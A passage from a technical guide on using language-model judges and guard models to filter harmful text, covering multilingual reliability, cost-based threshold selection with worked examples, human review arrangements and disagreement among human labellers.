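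Claims about languages need particular care. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that developers report coverage of 17 languages for one guard model and 119 for another. It adds that much of the multilingual training data for such models is machine-translated English, which may not contain the insults, slang and local references that people use. In *IndicSafe* (2026), GPT-4o judged responses in 12 South Asian languages, and its kappa against human reviewers was about 0.64. This figure combines all the languages, so it could hide poor agreement in one of them. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that several of the studies it reviewed also gave no separate figures for each language.

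A judge's consistency also depends on the type of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* translated responses from English into five languages and checked whether each judge's verdicts stayed the same. On advice in regulated fields and automated decisions about people, the model Command-A gave the same safety verdict 98.7 percent of the time, but it called nearly everything safe, and its chance-corrected agreement was only 0.09. On violence and other overt harms, the six judges' chance-corrected agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.80.

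A judge can also do well on a standard test without following the rubric. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. On average, the judges were about as accurate with no definition of safety as with a conventional one. The researchers then changed the definition. In one version, any mention of self-harm was safe and any mention of sexual content was unsafe. On prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the judges changed about 5 percent of their verdicts when more than 15 percent should have changed.

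The judges could understand the new definitions. The number of changed verdicts more than doubled when Alloula and colleagues removed all mention of safety and asked for a label of 1 or 2. Builders whose rubric differs from common standards should therefore try neutral labels. They can also explain unfamiliar terms in the prompt. On English texts with slang or events from after July 2024, a short explanation raised the judges' average F1 by 0.06.

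### Setting the threshold from the costs of errors

If the judge returns a probability that a text is harmful, the costs of the two errors determine the threshold. Allowing a text with probability p has an expected cost of p × (cost of a miss), and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × (cost of a false flag). Flagging is better when:

p > cost of a false flag / (cost of a false flag + cost of a miss)

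If missing a harmful document is 20 times as bad as deleting a harmless one, the filter should flag any document whose probability of being harmful is above 1/21, or about 5 percent.

A judge's score is rarely a true probability for the texts it will receive. Suppose the builder adjusted the scores on a test set that was half harmful, so that 90 percent of the texts scoring 0.9 were harmful. Among the 20,000 candidates, where only 4.5 percent are harmful, about 30 percent of the texts scoring 0.9 would be harmful. In the unfiltered corpus, about 1 percent would be. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) points out that developers often don't know the real ratio of harmful to harmless texts when they set a threshold. It uses a threshold of 0.5 in its own tests, which is reasonable for comparing models but has no particular advantage in a working filter. A builder can estimate the real ratio with the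 corrected count described above.

It is often simpler to try several thresholds on labelled candidates and compare the results. The middle row of this table shows the filter from the million-document example, and the other two rows use invented but plausible error rates.

| Threshold | Judge's recall | False positive rate | Harmful documents caught | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 0.5% | 720 | 96 |
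| Middle | 95% | 3% | 855 | 573 |
| Low | 99% | 10% | 891 | 1,910 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 135 more harmful documents and adds 477 false flags, or about 3.5 for each extra catch. Lowering it again, from middle to low, catches only 36 more and adds 1,337 false flags, or about 37 for each. The middle threshold is therefore best if missing a harmful document is between 3.5 and 37 times as bad as a false flag. The high threshold may be best for routine spam, and the low one is probably best for instructions that could kill many people, especially in a training corpus, where a false flag only deletes a document.

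A deeper search is also worth considering. If passing another 20,000 documents to the judge brought in 50 of the 100 harmful ones that the search missed, the judge would catch about 47 of them at the middle threshold and add about 600 false flags. That is about 13 false flags for each extra catch, far fewer than the 37 from lowering the judge's threshold, but the deeper search doubles the number of judge calls.

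These trade-offs have to be measured on the filter's own candidates. Qwen3Guard, one of the guards that Yang and colleagues tested, can label a response as disputed. Counting disputed responses as unsafe raised its recall from 45 to 60 percent and its false positive rate from 7 to 15 percent. In their test, where about a fifth of the responses were unsafe, this added about two false flags for each additional unsafe response caught. Among the 20,000 candidates here, the same changes in the rates would add about 12 false flags for each additional one caught.

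### Which cases should go to people?

Thomas and colleagues describe five ways to divide the work between a language model and human reviewers.

| Arrangement | What the model does | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-filtering | Clears harmless texts before people review the rest | High recall |
| Rapid escalation | Acts on urgent harm without waiting for a person | High precision |
| Autonomous rating | Decides every case | Precision and recall at least as good as people's |
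| Checking reviewers | Requests more reviewers when it disagrees with a person | Few unnecessary extra reviews |
| Assisting reviewers | Points out relevant passages | Reviewers who don't simply agree with it |

In a test of pre-filtering on a live Google review queue covering more than 20 policies, the model decided 41.5 percent of the queue automatically, with a recall of 95.1 percent. This substantially reduced the reviewers' work, but about one violating text in 20 never reached them. In a separate experiment, highlighting relevant passages raised reviewers' precision and recall by 9 to 11 percentage points. Newer models could probably clear more of the queue at the same recall.

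A filter can use two thresholds to combine pre-filtering with automatic flagging. In the million-document example, it could flag the 816 documents above the high threshold, clear everything below the low one, and send the 1,985 in between to people. If the reviewers made no mistakes, this would catch 891 harmful documents with 96 false flags, whereas the middle threshold alone would catch 855 with 573 false flags. At one minute per document, the review would take about 33 hours. Reviewers who wrongly flagged 5 percent of the harmless documents they read would add about 90 false flags.

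Human reviewers should check texts that the judge marks as unsure or judges differently on repeated runs, whatever their score. They should also check types of text on which the judge has performed badly in tests, such as stories or text in a language with few labelled examples. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which reports a multilingual testing exercise, calls language-model judges promising as a baseline but concludes that people still need to check subtle harms and responses with mixed signals.

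Reviewers should also read a small random sample of the texts that the filter decides automatically, because a judge can give a wrong verdict with high confidence. Thomas and colleagues recommend against sending an appeal back to the model that gave the verdict.

### Human labels as a standard

Every measurement in this section treats human labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues make this assumption explicit. Their method requires that people either agree or have a fixed way of settling disagreements. People often disagree about harmful content. The two experts who labelled Mendu and colleagues' web pages each had more than five years of experience, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.77. They discussed the pages they disagreed on and refined the guidelines.

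Disagreement of this size can change the results. Suppose two people label all 1,428 flags in the example, agreeing that 780 are harmful and 505 are harmless but disagreeing about the other 143. Precision is 55 percent if the disputed documents count as harmless and 65 percent if they count as harmful. Reporting both figures is more honest than using a third person's vote to produce a single number.

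Forcing one label on each text can also lead a builder to choose the wrong judge. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) argues that many texts have no single correct label, because the criteria are ambiguous or people disagree on principle. In its experiments, the usual method of comparing judges with one combined label per item sometimes selected a judge that performed up to 34 percent worse than the one a better method selected.

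Labels can record two kinds of judgment, which are best kept separate. The first is whether a text meets the rubric's conditions, such as giving advice on how to poison a victim. Careful readers should usually agree about this, so human labels are a sound standard for it if the readers know the language and have enough context. The second is whether the rubric should prohibit such texts at all, for example when a novelist asks for help with a murder scene. More labels can show how opinion divides on that, but whoever is responsible for the filter still has to decide.

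For texts that remain disputed, the builder should keep each person's label instead of only the majority's. The builder can then report the judge's errors on texts where everyone agrees separately from its verdicts on disputed texts. A verdict that matches one of two reasonable readers' labels isn't clearly a mistake, unlike one that misses harm every reader recognises.
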